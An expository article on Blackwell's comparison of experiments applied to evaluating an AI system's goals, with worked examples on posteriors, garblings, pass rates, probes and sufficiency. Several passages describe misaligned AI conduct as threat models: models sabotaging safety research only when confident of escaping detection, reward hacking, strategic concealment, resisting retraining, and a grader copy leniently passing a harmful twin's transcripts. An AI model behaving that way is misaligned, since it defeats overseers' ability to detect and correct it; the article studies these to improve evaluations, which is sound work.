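# Blackwell's comparison of experiments and how much evidence about an AI's goals a decision needs

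## Treating a test of an AI's goals as a statistical experiment

The comparison of experiments is a branch of statistical decision theory, which studies how to choose an action when the outcome depends on something unknown and evidence about it is available. An experiment here is any procedure whose results are more likely under some hypotheses than others, such as a blood test, a poll, or drawing one ball from an urn of unknown contents. The theory provides a way to measure how useful an experiment is to someone making a particular decision, and to identify when one experiment is at least as useful as another for any decision. Its standard form comes from two papers published in the 1950s by the American mathematician David Blackwell (1919–2010).

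A test of an AI system's goals fits this description, with the system's goal as the unknown and the test as the experiment. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its outputs score well, rather than programming a goal into it, and more than one goal could lead to the same good scores. Somebody must still decide whether to deploy the system or restrict what it can do, and much of the evidence comes from watching it in tests. They can calculate how much evidence is enough once they have written down the candidate goals, the payoffs and the probabilities, though writing these down is most of the difficulty.

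### What a goal is, for this purpose

A goal hypothesis is one that predicts how a system will behave, including in situations where nobody has tested it. This definition doesn't assume that the system has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns his idea into a formal measure. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) quote a similar definition, under which a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) to the extent that the hypothesis "the system maximises this function" predicts the decision well. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze scores high on the goal of getting cheese, while one that wanders at random gets the minimum score.

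Attributing goals to an AI is useful because a record of its good conduct doesn't cover every situation it could meet. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) conclude that observed behaviour only partly determines behaviour elsewhere, even for a competent agent that picks the best action according to its own model of the world. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximise an average outcome, and it has learned the exact effect of each. Two different causal models fit everything an observer could have seen. Suppose the patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Working through the example's equations, treatment 1 has an average outcome of 0.8 against 0.2 for treatment 0 under one model, while under the other treatment 0 has 0.8 against 0.4 for treatment 1. An observer who knows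 exactly what the AI is maximising therefore still cannot tell which treatment it would pick.

A usable goal hypothesis has to include the beliefs that turn the goal into predictions. Separating the goal from the beliefs is hard because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model with a goal. An observer can guess an animal's drives, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most cases, and then infer its beliefs. With language models, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes, both the goals and the beliefs are often uncertain, and there may be no fact about which of several equally predictive attributions is true.

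Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective property of the system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only an end to its hunger, and they see no general way to tell such goals apart. This may be a serious problem for the philosophy of mind, but it is less serious for a decision, because the decision determines how finely to divide the possibilities. Two hypotheses can be listed as one if the probability of each test result and the payoff of each available action are the same under both. They need to be listed separately if they imply different outcomes after deployment.

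This reply does not answer the whole objection, because the theory still needs a list of candidate goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that such a list assumes someone can enumerate them. A goal missing from the list starts with a probability of zero, and no test result can raise that probability.

### States, actions and payoffs

Decision theorists call the unknown the state. This constructed example has three possible states. In state 0, the system has the goal its developers intended. In state 1, it has a harmful goal, such as acquiring computing resources. In state 2, it has a different harmful goal, such as preventing its own retraining. The prior, which is the probability the decision maker assigns to each state before seeing any test result, is 1/3 for each.

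A decision problem consists of a set of actions, a payoff for each action in each state, and a prior. The constructed example has two. The deploy-or-restrict decision includes only the first two actions below. The repair decision adds two more, each of which fixes one harmful goal and achieves nothing if the AI does not have that goal.

| Action (constructed example) | State 0: intended goal | State 1: harmful goal | State 2: other harmful goal |
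|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repair for state 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Repair for state 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Let p be the probability of state 0. Deploying has an expected payoff of 2p, and restricting has an expected payoff of 1 − p, because restricting has a payoff of 1 in either harmful state. Deploying is therefore at least as good as restricting when 2p ≥ 1 − p, which simplifies to p ≥ 1/3.

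A threshold of one third would be reckless for a powerful system, but the method can account for greater harm through the payoffs. If deploying a system with a harmful goal had a payoff of −10 instead of 0, the same comparison would give a threshold of 11/13, or about 85%. The milder payoffs keep the arithmetic short and match an audit problem in *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026), a mathematical paper on monitoring.

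### The probability table of a test

A table can fully describe an experiment. It has one row for each state and one column for each possible result, which statisticians call a signal. Each row gives the probability of each signal if that state is the true one, so each row adds up to 1, but the columns need not add up to 1.

In the constructed example, the full record of the test has three possible results. Result a means that the evaluators saw nothing suspicious, and results b and c mean that they saw one of two different kinds of suspicious conduct. The evaluators may also pass on a cruder report, the alarm summary, which merges b and c into a single "alarm".

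| State (constructed example) | a | b | c | Summary: quiet (a) | Summary: alarm (b or c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: intended goal | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1: harmful goal | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2: other harmful goal | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A system with a harmful goal still gets a clean result three times in ten. A system with a misaligned objective may behave helpfully because good behaviour is useful to it, so there is reason to expect such rates to be well above zero in practice. For the same reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls behavioural success an increasingly weak signal of alignment as systems grow more capable.

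Real tests have the same structure, but most of the probabilities in their tables are unknown. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, one of them unreleased at the time. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company in simulated scenarios, and evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for sabotage of safety research. The two possible signals are sabotage and no sabotage. The evaluators warn that they might not catch a model inclined to sabotage, since it might act only when highly confident of escaping detection, or wait for some other trigger. The probability of seeing no sabotage from a model with a harmful goal is therefore unknown and could be large.

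### From a result to a probability

The 0.9 in the top row is the probability of a quiet result if the goal is the intended one. The decision maker needs the reverse, the probability that the goal is the intended one after a quiet result. Bayes' rule calculates this by multiplying each state's prior by the probability of the observed signal in that state, then dividing each product by the sum of the products over all the states. This gives the posterior, the probability of each state once the signal is known.

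For a quiet result in the constructed example, the products of prior and likelihood are 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3 for state 0 and 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1 for each harmful state. Their sum, 0.5, is the overall probability of a quiet result. The posterior probability of state 0 is therefore 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A hasty reader could mistake the table's 0.9 for this posterior, but 0.9 is the probability of a quiet result given state 0. For an alarm, the products are 1/30, 7/30 and 7/30, which also sum to 0.5, so the posterior probability of state 0 is 1/15, or about 7%.

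The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, equals the prior: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1/15 = 1/3. This holds for every experiment, and QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture with worked code, demonstrates it on small tables. A developer who fully expects a test to raise confidence in a system has either a wrong prior or a wrong table. A good test spreads the posteriors apart, so that different results call for different actions.

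### The value of an experiment

The value of an experiment is the expected payoff of someone who sees its signal and then chooses the best action. In *The Value and Cost of Information*, Tamuz (2026) computes this value by finding the best achievable payoff at each possible posterior, then averaging those payoffs over the posteriors that the experiment can produce. The same method applies to the constructed example of the deploy-or-restrict decision, where the best achievable payoff is the larger of 2p and 1 − p.

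With no test, p stays at 1/3. Deploying and restricting both have an expected payoff of 2/3, so the decision maker is indifferent and the value is 2/3.

With the alarm summary, a quiet result brings p to 0.6. Deploying then has an expected utility of 1.2 and restricting 0.4, so the decision maker deploys. An alarm brings p to 1/15. Deploying then has an expected utility of 2/15 and restricting 14/15, so the decision maker restricts. Each result occurs half the time, so the value is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 14/15 = 16/15, or about 1.07.

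A decision maker who knew the state would deploy in state 0 for a payoff of 2 and restrict in the other two states for a payoff of 1. The value would be (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/3, and no experiment can exceed it. The alarm summary gains 2/5 over having no test, which is 60% of the 2/3 that certainty would gain, even though the test is unreliable and has only two possible results.

In the repair decision, all four actions have an expected payoff of 2/3 without a test. Certainty about the goal raises this to 2, because a known harmful goal is now worth fixing. Evidence can therefore improve this decision more than the deploy-or-restrict decision, but it must also tell the two harmful goals apart. The alarm summary discards that distinction, which lowers the expected payoff here but not in the deploy-or-restrict decision.

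An experiment can never have a lower value than no experiment, because the decision maker can always ignore the signal and take the action that was best without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives this reason in applying the same calculation to the advice an AI gives a human. This holds only if the decision maker uses the signal optimally. Someone who mistakes the table's 0.9 for a posterior, or who works from a wrong table, can easily end up worse off than with no test.

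Whether an experiment has any value for a decision depends on the prior as well as on the test. The prior in the constructed example is exactly at the threshold of 1/3, where evidence can contribute most to the choice between deploying and restricting the system. If p instead starts above 7/9, with the rest divided equally between the harmful states, it stays above 1/3 even after an alarm, so the decision maker deploys the system whatever the result. If p starts below 1/7, with the rest divided the same way, even a quiet result is too weak to justify deployment. The test cannot change the decision in either case. Two evaluators can therefore agree on every number in the probability table and still reasonably disagree about whether the test is worth running.

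### Why coherent behaviour is not enough

A test whose rows are all the same is worthless at every prior and for every set of payoffs. A check for coherence comes close to this. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes scoring language models on whether their answers fit together. One check is whether a model's stated probabilities expose it to a combination of bets that loses money however events turn out. Another is whether its purchases at varying prices are consistent with maximising some utility function. The proposal rests on representation theorems, under which choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective accounts for them. Coherence can therefore be checked from the model's answers alone, without judging which answers are right.

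The theorems show that a coherent system acts as if it has some objective, but that could be any objective. Andrews writes that a model that satisfies every axiom behaves in accordance with a definite prior and utility function, "but both could be terrible". In the constructed example, suppose that the system would pursue any of the three goals with equal consistency and would pass a coherence check with probability 0.95 in each state. A pass then leaves the probability of state 0 at 1/3, and the value with the check is 2/3, the same as with no test. Andrews reports that in a 2023 experiment GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on a coherence index with a maximum of 1, higher than human subjects in comparable designs. Such a score is evidence about which goal a system has only if harmful goals tend to come with more or less coherence than good ones.

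The choices behind the score may be highly relevant to the model's goals. Andrews suggests that once a model passes, an evaluator could examine which priors and utility functions are consistent with its choices. This is a different experiment on the same data, and its rows need not be identical.

### Origin of the theory, and its use on AI so far

Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman introduced the method of comparing experiments in work that QuantEcon dates to 1949. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, adopted it, using definitions close to those above but with losses instead of payoffs and no prior. An experiment is a list of probability distributions, one per state. An action is a list of losses, one per state. In the constructed example, written as payoffs, deploying is (2, 0, 0) and restricting is (0, 1, 1). One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever the set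 of actions, every list of expected losses achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, completed the proof that this holds exactly when the results of the first experiment can be used to imitate the second, which is now called Blackwell's theorem.

As of late 2026, no published work appears to apply this theory directly to the goals of AI systems. Existing applications each cover part of the problem. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, uses Blackwell's ranking to describe what an AI system knows. In that account, the AI is the decision maker and the world is the unknown, and a system whose picture of the world is a degraded copy of reality will make worse decisions, whatever its objective. *Friend or Foe* (2025) treats the AI as the unknown,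 with two possible types, one that wants to help the designer and one that wants to do harm. It studies how to limit the information and discretion the designer gives the AI, and leaves detecting misalignment through tests to other work.

Liu comes closest to treating a test of an AI's goals as a statistical experiment. In Liu's application, state 0 is honest execution of a task, and states 1 and 2 are kinds of deviation, such as reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting the scoring method) or strategic concealment. The signals are logs, tool calls, test results and human reviews, and the decision is whether to continue deployment or to audit or restrict the AI. One of Liu's two experiments has two possible results, the first of which occurs with probability 1/2 in state 0, 1/5 in state 1 and 4/5 in state 2. This experiment separates the two deviations from each other fairly well,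 but either result leaves the probability of state 0 at 1/3. It is therefore worth 2/3 for the choice between deploying and restricting, the same as having no test. The other experiment separates the deviations less sharply but is worth 32/45, or about 0.71, for the same choice.

The mathematics applies to goals without change, because it depends only on the probability tables and the payoffs, but the interpretation is harder to transfer. Liu treats monitoring as a problem of incentives, in which an agent chooses whether to deviate and the threat of restriction can deter it. In a test of goals, the system already has its goal when the test begins. Deterrence may stop the bad conduct without changing the goal, so a clean record under deterrence is weak evidence about what the system would do when nobody is watching.

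## When one test is better for every decision

The values calculated so far depend on particular payoffs and a particular prior. Evaluators often have to choose a test before anyone has settled either, or they give the results to a developer and a regulator who weigh the same harms differently. But for some pairs of tests, the first is at least as valuable as the second whatever the payoffs and prior are. Blackwell's theorem identifies these pairs when there are finitely many states. They are the pairs in which the second test is a garbling of the first.

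Garbling an experiment means processing its signal, with or without added noise, in a way that does not depend on the state. Deleting half of a report garbles it, and so does reading it out over a bad telephone line. The Blackwell order ranks an experiment at least as high as any garbling of it. The order is partial because in many pairs of tests neither is a garbling of the other, and each test in such a pair is better for some decision.

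### The matrix that turns a record into a summary

Let F be the probability table of an experiment, with a row for each state s and a column for each signal x. A processing rule is another table, M, with a row for each original signal x and a column for each new signal y. Its entry M(y|x) is the probability of reporting y after seeing x, so each row adds up to 1. The table of the garbled experiment, G, is the matrix product of the two:

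G = FM, or entry by entry, G(y|s) = Σₓ F(x|s) M(y|x)

The entries of M do not mention the state, which is how the definition rules out processing that depends on it. In the constructed example, this matrix turns the full record into the alarm summary:

| Result in the full record (constructed example) | Report "quiet" | Report "alarm" |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 |

In state 1, for instance, the probability of an alarm is 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7, as it should be. Entries strictly between 0 and 1 represent noise. If a clerk misfiled one clean result in twenty as an alarm, the top row would be 0.95 and 0.05.

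No processing rule can produce the full record from the summary. The summary has identical rows for states 1 and 2, so anything computed from it does too, but the full record has different rows for those states. The full record is therefore strictly above the summary in the Blackwell order, and by the theorem it must be worth more in at least one decision, such as the repair decision.

### Why a garbling is never worth more

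The easy half of the theorem has a short proof, which works by imitation. Take any decision problem, with payoffs u(action, state), and any rule d that assigns an action d(y) to each signal y of the garbled experiment G. A decision maker who sees only the signal x of the original experiment F can copy this rule. They draw a y at random, using the probabilities M(y|x), and take the action d(y). In state s their expected payoff is

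Σₓ F(x|s) Σᵧ M(y|x) u(d(y), s) = Σᵧ G(y|s) u(d(y), s)

The right-hand side is the expected payoff in state s of someone who sees G's signal and follows d. The two sides are equal because G = FM. Since they are equal in every state, their averages under any prior are also equal.

The imitator doesn't need the random draw. For a given x, its expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of the actions d(y), and the best of those actions does at least as well as the average. So some non-random rule based on F does at least as well as d. This holds for every d, including the best rule available with G, so F is worth at least as much as G. M must not depend on the state, because the imitator doesn't know the state and otherwise couldn't carry out the draw.

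### Why only a garbling is never worth more

The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it for two states in 1951 and for the general case in his 1953 paper. The proof can be sketched using attainable payoff vectors, which list a decision rule's expected payoff in each state. In the constructed deploy-or-restrict decision with the alarm summary, a decision maker who deploys on a quiet result and restricts on an alarm attains (1.8, 0.7, 0.7). Always deploying attains (2, 0, 0), always restricting attains (0, 1, 1), and deploying only on an alarm attains (0.2, 0.3, 0.3). By randomising between these rules, the decision maker can attain any vector in the parallelogram with these four corners.

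Now suppose that no processing rule turns F into G. The tables that garbling F can produce form a closed, bounded and convex set, because a mixture of two processing rules is also a processing rule. G lies outside this set. The separating hyperplane theorem says that some flat surface then has the whole set on one side and G on the other. In numbers, there is a weight w(y, s) for each signal y of G and each state s such that

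Σₛ Σᵧ G(y|s) w(y, s) > Σₛ Σᵧ (FM)(y|s) w(y, s) for every processing rule M

The weights can serve as payoffs in a decision problem. The decision maker has one action for each signal y of G, that action pays w(y, s) in state s, and all the states are equally likely. Someone who sees the signal of G can take the matching action, and the entries of their payoff vector then add up to the left-hand side. Someone who sees the signal of F must choose an action, perhaps at random, for each x. A table of such choices is a processing rule M, so the entries of any payoff vector they can attain add up to one of the smaller sums on the right. The vector attained with G therefore cannot be attained with F, and G is worth strictly more in this decision problem.

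Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, reaches the same result through a zero-sum game in which one player chooses losses to exploit any gap between FM and G, and the other chooses M to close it. Either way, the proof is constructive. Whenever one test fails to dominate another, it gives a specific set of payoffs under which the first test does worse, and evaluators can ask whether anyone will ever face those payoffs.

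### The spread of posteriors

An equivalent condition uses only the posteriors, without the processing rule. F is above G exactly when the posteriors that F produces are a mean-preserving spread of those that G produces. Each posterior of G is then a weighted average of posteriors of F, with weights that also reproduce the overall frequency of each posterior of F. In the constructed example, the alarm gives the three states the posterior (1/15, 7/15, 7/15). Result b gives (1/15, 12/15, 2/15) and result c gives (1/15, 2/15, 12/15), which average to the alarm posterior. The quiet posterior is the same in both experiments. QuantEcon notes that checking the condition at a single prior is enough if that prior gives every state some probability.

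Each action's expected payoff is linear in the posterior. The best achievable payoff is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex, and spreading out the posteriors without changing their mean never lowers its average. For concave measures of uncertainty, such as Shannon entropy, the same spreading never raises the average, so a garbling leaves at least as much expected uncertainty as the original experiment.

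No single measure of information can replace Blackwell's order. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee et al., 2017) gives an example with two experiments on a pair of equally likely states. In AI testing terms, the first test flags every system with a harmful goal but also flags 10% of those with the intended goal. The second never flags a system with the intended goal but misses 10% of the harmful ones. By symmetry, the tests reduce entropy equally, yet neither is a garbling of the other. If the payoff is 2 for deploying a good system, 1 for restricting a harmful one, and 0 for either mistake, the first test is worth 1.4 and the second 1.45. If the payoff for deploying a harmful system is −10 instead, the first test is still worth 1.4, but the second is worth only 0.95.

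### Checking for a garbling

A computer can check whether one table is a garbling of another by solving a linear program, which means searching for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the entries of M. They must be non-negative, each row must add up to 1, and FM must equal G. The alarm summary has six unknowns and nine equations, three for the rows of M and six for the entries of G. The program finds a solution if there is one. Otherwise, its dual (a companion problem that certifies when the original has no solution) supplies the weights w(y, s), which define a decision in which G is worth more than F.

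QuantEcon uses a slightly different search, which minimises the distance between FM and G. For a pair of two-state experiments, one with three signals and one with two, the remaining distance is practically zero in one direction and 0.144 in the other.

When the tables are estimates, a small error can make the check give the wrong answer. Suppose, in the constructed example, that evaluators estimate the alarm summary's table from a separate batch of runs and get 0.91 instead of 0.90 for a quiet result in state 0, with everything else unchanged. In the only M that solves the equations, the probability of reporting "quiet" after result a is then about 1.012, which is impossible. The program therefore reports that the summary is not a garbling of the record, even though the evaluators computed every summary from a record. A ranking based on how the data were produced is much safer than one based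 on measured error rates. It also requires far less knowledge, because it holds whatever the numbers in the table are, which is useful for tests of AI goals, where most of those numbers are unknown.

### Garblings in the testing of AI systems

The pass rate is a common garbling in AI testing. Evaluators run a model through a hundred scenarios and keep the full transcripts. A grader marks each transcript pass or fail, and a report gives the percentage that passed. Each step processes the output of the step before, so the pass rate is a garbling of the transcripts, and the matrix for the whole chain is the product of the matrices for the steps. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) proves the same chaining property for what it calls Blackwell coarsening. If the pass rate is 97%, the three failures could be formatting mistakes or attempts to disable a monitor. Someone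 who can read the transcripts can do at least as well in any decision as someone who has only the percentage.

The theorem assumes a decision maker who can work out the right posterior from any signal without time or effort. A regulator with only an afternoon may decide better with a good two-page summary than with the ten thousand pages of logs behind it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which ranks evidence by what it contains. The summary adds no evidence, but it does processing that the regulator has no time to do.

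The definition also requires that, for a given transcript, the grader's verdict not depend on the state. The grader can be noisy, since M includes noise, but a grader that is a copy of the model under test may break this condition. If the model has a harmful goal, the copy may have it too, and may pass transcripts that a copy with the intended goal would fail. No single M then describes the grading, so the theorem doesn't show that the transcripts are at least as good as the verdicts for every decision. An evaluator who reads both might even learn more than from the transcripts alone, because unexplained leniency could be evidence about the goal.

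The other important case is access to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. Suppose one auditor sees only the outputs, and another sees both the outputs and the activations. The processing rule that turns the second auditor's evidence into the first's is to drop the activations. So for the same model and the same scenarios, the second auditor's test is at least as valuable for every decision, and we don't need evidence that anybody can interpret activations to conclude this. The size of the advantage is an empirical matter, and it is zero if the activations reveal nothing about the goal beyond what the outputs reveal.

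Evaluators who look inside a model typically reduce its activations to the score of a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property such as deception. Blackwell's order generally does not rank this score against the model's outputs, because neither is a garbling of the other. Auditors who rely on a probe instead of reading outputs may therefore do worse on some decisions.

Evaluators can still rank two tests in this way if they know how each test responds to a disposition, such as a readiness to sabotage research, but not how likely each goal is to produce that disposition. Let L be the unknown table of probabilities of dispositions given goals, and suppose that the goal affects the results only through the disposition. If G = FM holds for dispositions, then LG = (LF)M holds for goals, with the same M. Rauh and colleagues state the general result that applying the same noise to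 the inputs of both experiments preserves their order.

### When better evidence makes a decision worse

The proof compares the best rule for one experiment with the best rule for another, so it guarantees nothing to someone who updates incorrectly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) examines which updating rules guarantee that more information never hurts. It considers rules that start from the correct posterior and distort it in the same way whatever the signal was. With more than two states, the only continuous rules of this kind with that guarantee are Bayes' rule and the rule of holding the same belief regardless of the evidence.

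Double counting is an easy mistake of this kind, because a transcript and the score computed from it can look like two pieces of evidence. Suppose that in the constructed repair decision, repairing for one harmful goal when the system has the other now has a payoff of −20. After result b, the correct probabilities are 80% for state 1 and about 13% for state 2, so the repair for state 1 has an expected payoff of 1.6 − 2.67, or about −1.07, and restricting is better at 14/15. An evaluator who counts the result twice gets probabilities of about 97% and 3%, calculates an expected payoff of about 1.4 for the repair, and chooses it. After result c, they make the same mistake with states 1 and 2 swapped. Their true expected payoff with the full record is 1/15.

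With only the alarm summary, the same evaluator, still counting twice, considers the two harmful goals equally likely after an alarm. They correctly choose to restrict, and their expected payoff is 16/15. The coarser report keeps their mistake from harming the decision, though fixing the arithmetic would too.

### Two examples from 1951

Blackwell's 1951 paper ends with two examples that point in opposite directions. The encouraging one concerns two characteristics in a population. A statistician knows what share of people has each, and knows that the two are either unrelated or associated to a known degree, but not which. For each observation, the statistician picks a group (people with one of the characteristics, or people without it), draws a person from it at random and checks for the other characteristic. Which group should the statistician sample?

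A constructed version for AI uses an archive of transcripts. In 10% of them the model remarks that it may be in a test, and in 30% it refuses a request. If the two are unrelated, 3% of the transcripts contain both. The alternative is that 6% do. With even odds between these possibilities at the start, one transcript from each group has the following effect:

| Group sampled (constructed numbers) | Chance of finding the other feature if unrelated | The same if associated | Probability of association after finding it | After not finding it |
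|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the remark (10%) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 67% | 36% |
| With a refusal (30%) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 67% | 47% |
| Without a refusal (70%) | 0.10 | 0.057 | 36% | 51% |
| Without the remark (90%) | 0.30 | 0.267 | 47% | 51% |

When there are two states and each test has two signals, one test is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the range between its two posteriors contains both of the other's. The range from 36% to 67% contains all the others, so reviewers should read transcripts that contain the remark, whatever decision they face. Transcripts without the remark are the worst choice for every decision. Neither of the two middle groups is better than the other for every decision. Blackwell proved that the rarest of the four groups is always best, and that sampling only from it beats every other combination of the same number of observations. The paper also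 states, without proof, that sampling only from the rarest group beats plans that pick the next group based on earlier results.

The discouraging example has three states and a test with two possible results. The probabilities of a positive result in the three states are (0, 1/2, 1). The test looks powerful because it separates the two outer states with certainty, but garbling it can only produce two-result tests whose middle probability is exactly halfway between the outer two. A test with probabilities (0.49, 0.50, 0.51) is therefore a garbling of it. If the last number is 0.52 instead, neither test is better for every decision, even though the second test barely distinguishes the states.

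The feeble test is more useful than the strong one for a bet on the middle state. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and the bet wins 2 in the middle state and loses 1 otherwise. Either result of the strong test leaves the probability of the middle state at exactly 1/3, so the bet breaks even and the test is worth nothing to the bettor. A negative result from the feeble test raises that probability to about 33.6%, which makes the bet very slightly favourable. The expected gain, before seeing the result, is about 0.003. Blackwell's order ranks one test above another only if it is at least as good for every decision, so this small gain is enough to prevent the strong test from ranking above the feeble one, even though anyone would endorse that ranking in practice.

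The example is typical of three-state tests with two results. Describing such a test takes three numbers, but its garblings have only two degrees of freedom, so they form a flat sheet in a three-dimensional space. Two tests picked at random will therefore almost never be comparable. Real audits consider many more than three goal hypotheses, and each added hypothesis adds a dimension to the space while the garblings of a two-result test still have only two degrees of freedom.

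Dominance can be more robust when tests have more results. The constructed full record has as many signals as states, and no row of its table is a combination of the others. If a clerk sometimes misfiles each of its results, so that every entry of M lies strictly between 0 and 1, the full record still dominates the noisy summary after any sufficiently small change to either table. In most pairs of separately designed tests, however, neither dominates the other. Later work has weakened the order's requirement, either by restricting the class of decisions or by measuring how far one test's best imitation of the other falls short.

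Running two tests is at least as good as running either one alone. But when Blackwell's order cannot rank the two, there may be no least informative test that is at least as good as each of them, as Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) prove in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*. A regulator who wanted to require the minimum that is as good as each test for every purpose might therefore find that no such minimum exists.

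### Merging goals can hide a difference between tests

Evaluators can make comparisons easier by using fewer states, for example by sorting all the candidate goals into "aligned" and "misaligned". An example in Rauh and colleagues shows how this goes wrong. There are three states, two tests that each read 0 or 1, and two actions, A and B:

| State | Prior | Test 1 reads 0 | Test 2 reads 0 | Payoff of A | Payoff of B |
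|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Test 2 can be worse than test 1 for some decisions, even though it can distinguish state 0 from state 1 and test 1 cannot. If those two states are merged, the tests become identical, since each reads 0 with probability 2/3 in the merged state and never in state 2. With test 1, the decision maker takes action A on a 0 and B on a 1, for an expected payoff of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. With test 2, the best expected payoff is 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8.

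Test 2 even provides about twice as much Shannon information about the state, roughly 0.66 bits against 0.31. Much of that information helps identify state 0, where both actions have a payoff of zero. In state 1, where the choice of action matters, test 1 leads the decision maker to the right action two times in three, and test 2 only one time in three.

The tests are equivalent for decisions whose payoffs treat states 0 and 1 alike. The decision in the table treats them differently, so the equivalence does not apply to it, and the result that Rauh and colleagues call paradoxical involves no contradiction. In an AI audit, two monitors may catch the same share of misaligned systems, one by catching most systems that seek computing resources and the other by catching most systems that resist retraining. If one of those goals would cause more harm than the other, equal detection rates do not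 make the monitors interchangeable.

### Why the order is a poor definition of knowledge

Blackwell's order ranks information by its usefulness across all goals, so it might seem to define what an AI system knows. Under this definition, information counts as knowledge to the extent that it helps with a wide range of decisions. An overseer has reason to distinguish a system that has worked out how its monitors operate from one that has only stored files from which someone could work it out.

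Every piece of information helps with some decision, so a ranking over all payoff functions has to count it. For example, a file's timestamp is valuable if there is a payoff of 1 for naming its last digit. Blackwell's order also gets the overseer's comparison backwards. Whatever the system worked out from the files came from processing them, so the unread files rank at least as high as the system's understanding. Separating the two would require a narrower set of decisions or a limit on how much computing the decision maker can do.

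Evaluators have the same difficulty when they use Blackwell's order to choose tests. In the constructed example, the order ranks the full record above the alarm summary even when the decision maker can only deploy or restrict the AI and has no use for the extra detail.

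## When a summary of the evidence is enough for one decision

Blackwell's order puts the alarm summary below the full record because at least one decision depends on the difference between results b and c. A developer who only has to choose between deploying and restricting the system doesn't need a summary that works for every decision. Statisticians call a summary sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about the state. Decision-relative sufficiency is a weaker property, which requires only that a summary give the same expected payoff as the full data in one specified decision problem. The alarm summary has this weaker property in some problems but not others, and a short calculation shows which.

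### Sufficiency in the ordinary sense

The British statistician Ronald Fisher introduced sufficiency in 1922. *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003), a chapter of MIT lecture notes, gives the modern definition. When there are finitely many signals, a summary is sufficient if the full results have the same probabilities in every state once the summary's value is known.

Suppose that evaluators run a test ten times, independently and with the same alarm probability each time, and report only that three runs ended in an alarm. The three alarms could have occurred in 120 different orders. Given the count, these orders are all equally likely whatever the alarm probability is, and so whatever the system's goal is. A reader could therefore write down three alarms and seven quiet runs, shuffle them, and get a sequence with the same distribution as the real one, whatever the goal. Any decision rule would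 do equally well on average with the shuffled sequence, so the count is enough for any decision. The count and the sequence are garblings of each other. But if the system remembers earlier runs and behaves differently in later ones, the order may carry evidence that the count leaves out.

The alarm summary of a single run in the constructed example does not meet the definition. Given an alarm, the probability that the result was b is 0.05/0.1 = 1/2 in state 0, 0.6/0.7 = 6/7 in state 1 and 0.1/0.7 = 1/7 in state 2. A reader would need to know the state to reconstruct the record with the right probabilities.

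The factorization criterion, which Jerzy Neyman first gave in 1935, makes sufficiency easier to check. A summary T is sufficient exactly when the probability table splits into two factors:

F(x|s) = g(s, T(x)) h(x)

The factor g may depend on the state, but it depends on the data only through the summary, and h does not depend on the state. If T is sufficient, g can be the probability of the summary's value in state s, and h the probability of x given that value. Conversely, if F(x|s) factors this way, dividing it by the total probability of all signals with the same summary value as x cancels g. The result is a ratio of values of h that is the same in every state, so T is sufficient.

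If b and c have the same summary value, the criterion requires the ratio F(b|s)/F(c|s) to be the same in every state. In the constructed example the ratio is 1, 6 and 1/6 in the three states, so a summary that merges b and c is not sufficient. In general, a sufficient summary can merge two signals only if their columns in the table are proportional. De Heide (2026) points out in *Statistical reduction before the target is known* that when no two columns are proportional, the only sufficient summaries are relabellings of the data. No two columns are proportional in the full record, so shortening it always makes it worse for some decision.

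Real transcripts can run to thousands of pages, but in principle the criterion allows evaluators to reduce them to a few numbers. With two goal hypotheses, the likelihood ratio (the probability of the transcript under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other) is a sufficient statistic. With three hypotheses, two such ratios are enough, provided that every transcript is possible under all three. An evaluator who had these ratios could delete the transcripts and lose nothing for any decision about the three goals. But calculating them requires the probability table, which nobody has for a real audit. The ratios are also sufficient only for the goals on the list, so if somebody later proposes a fourth, the deleted pages may have contained evidence about it.

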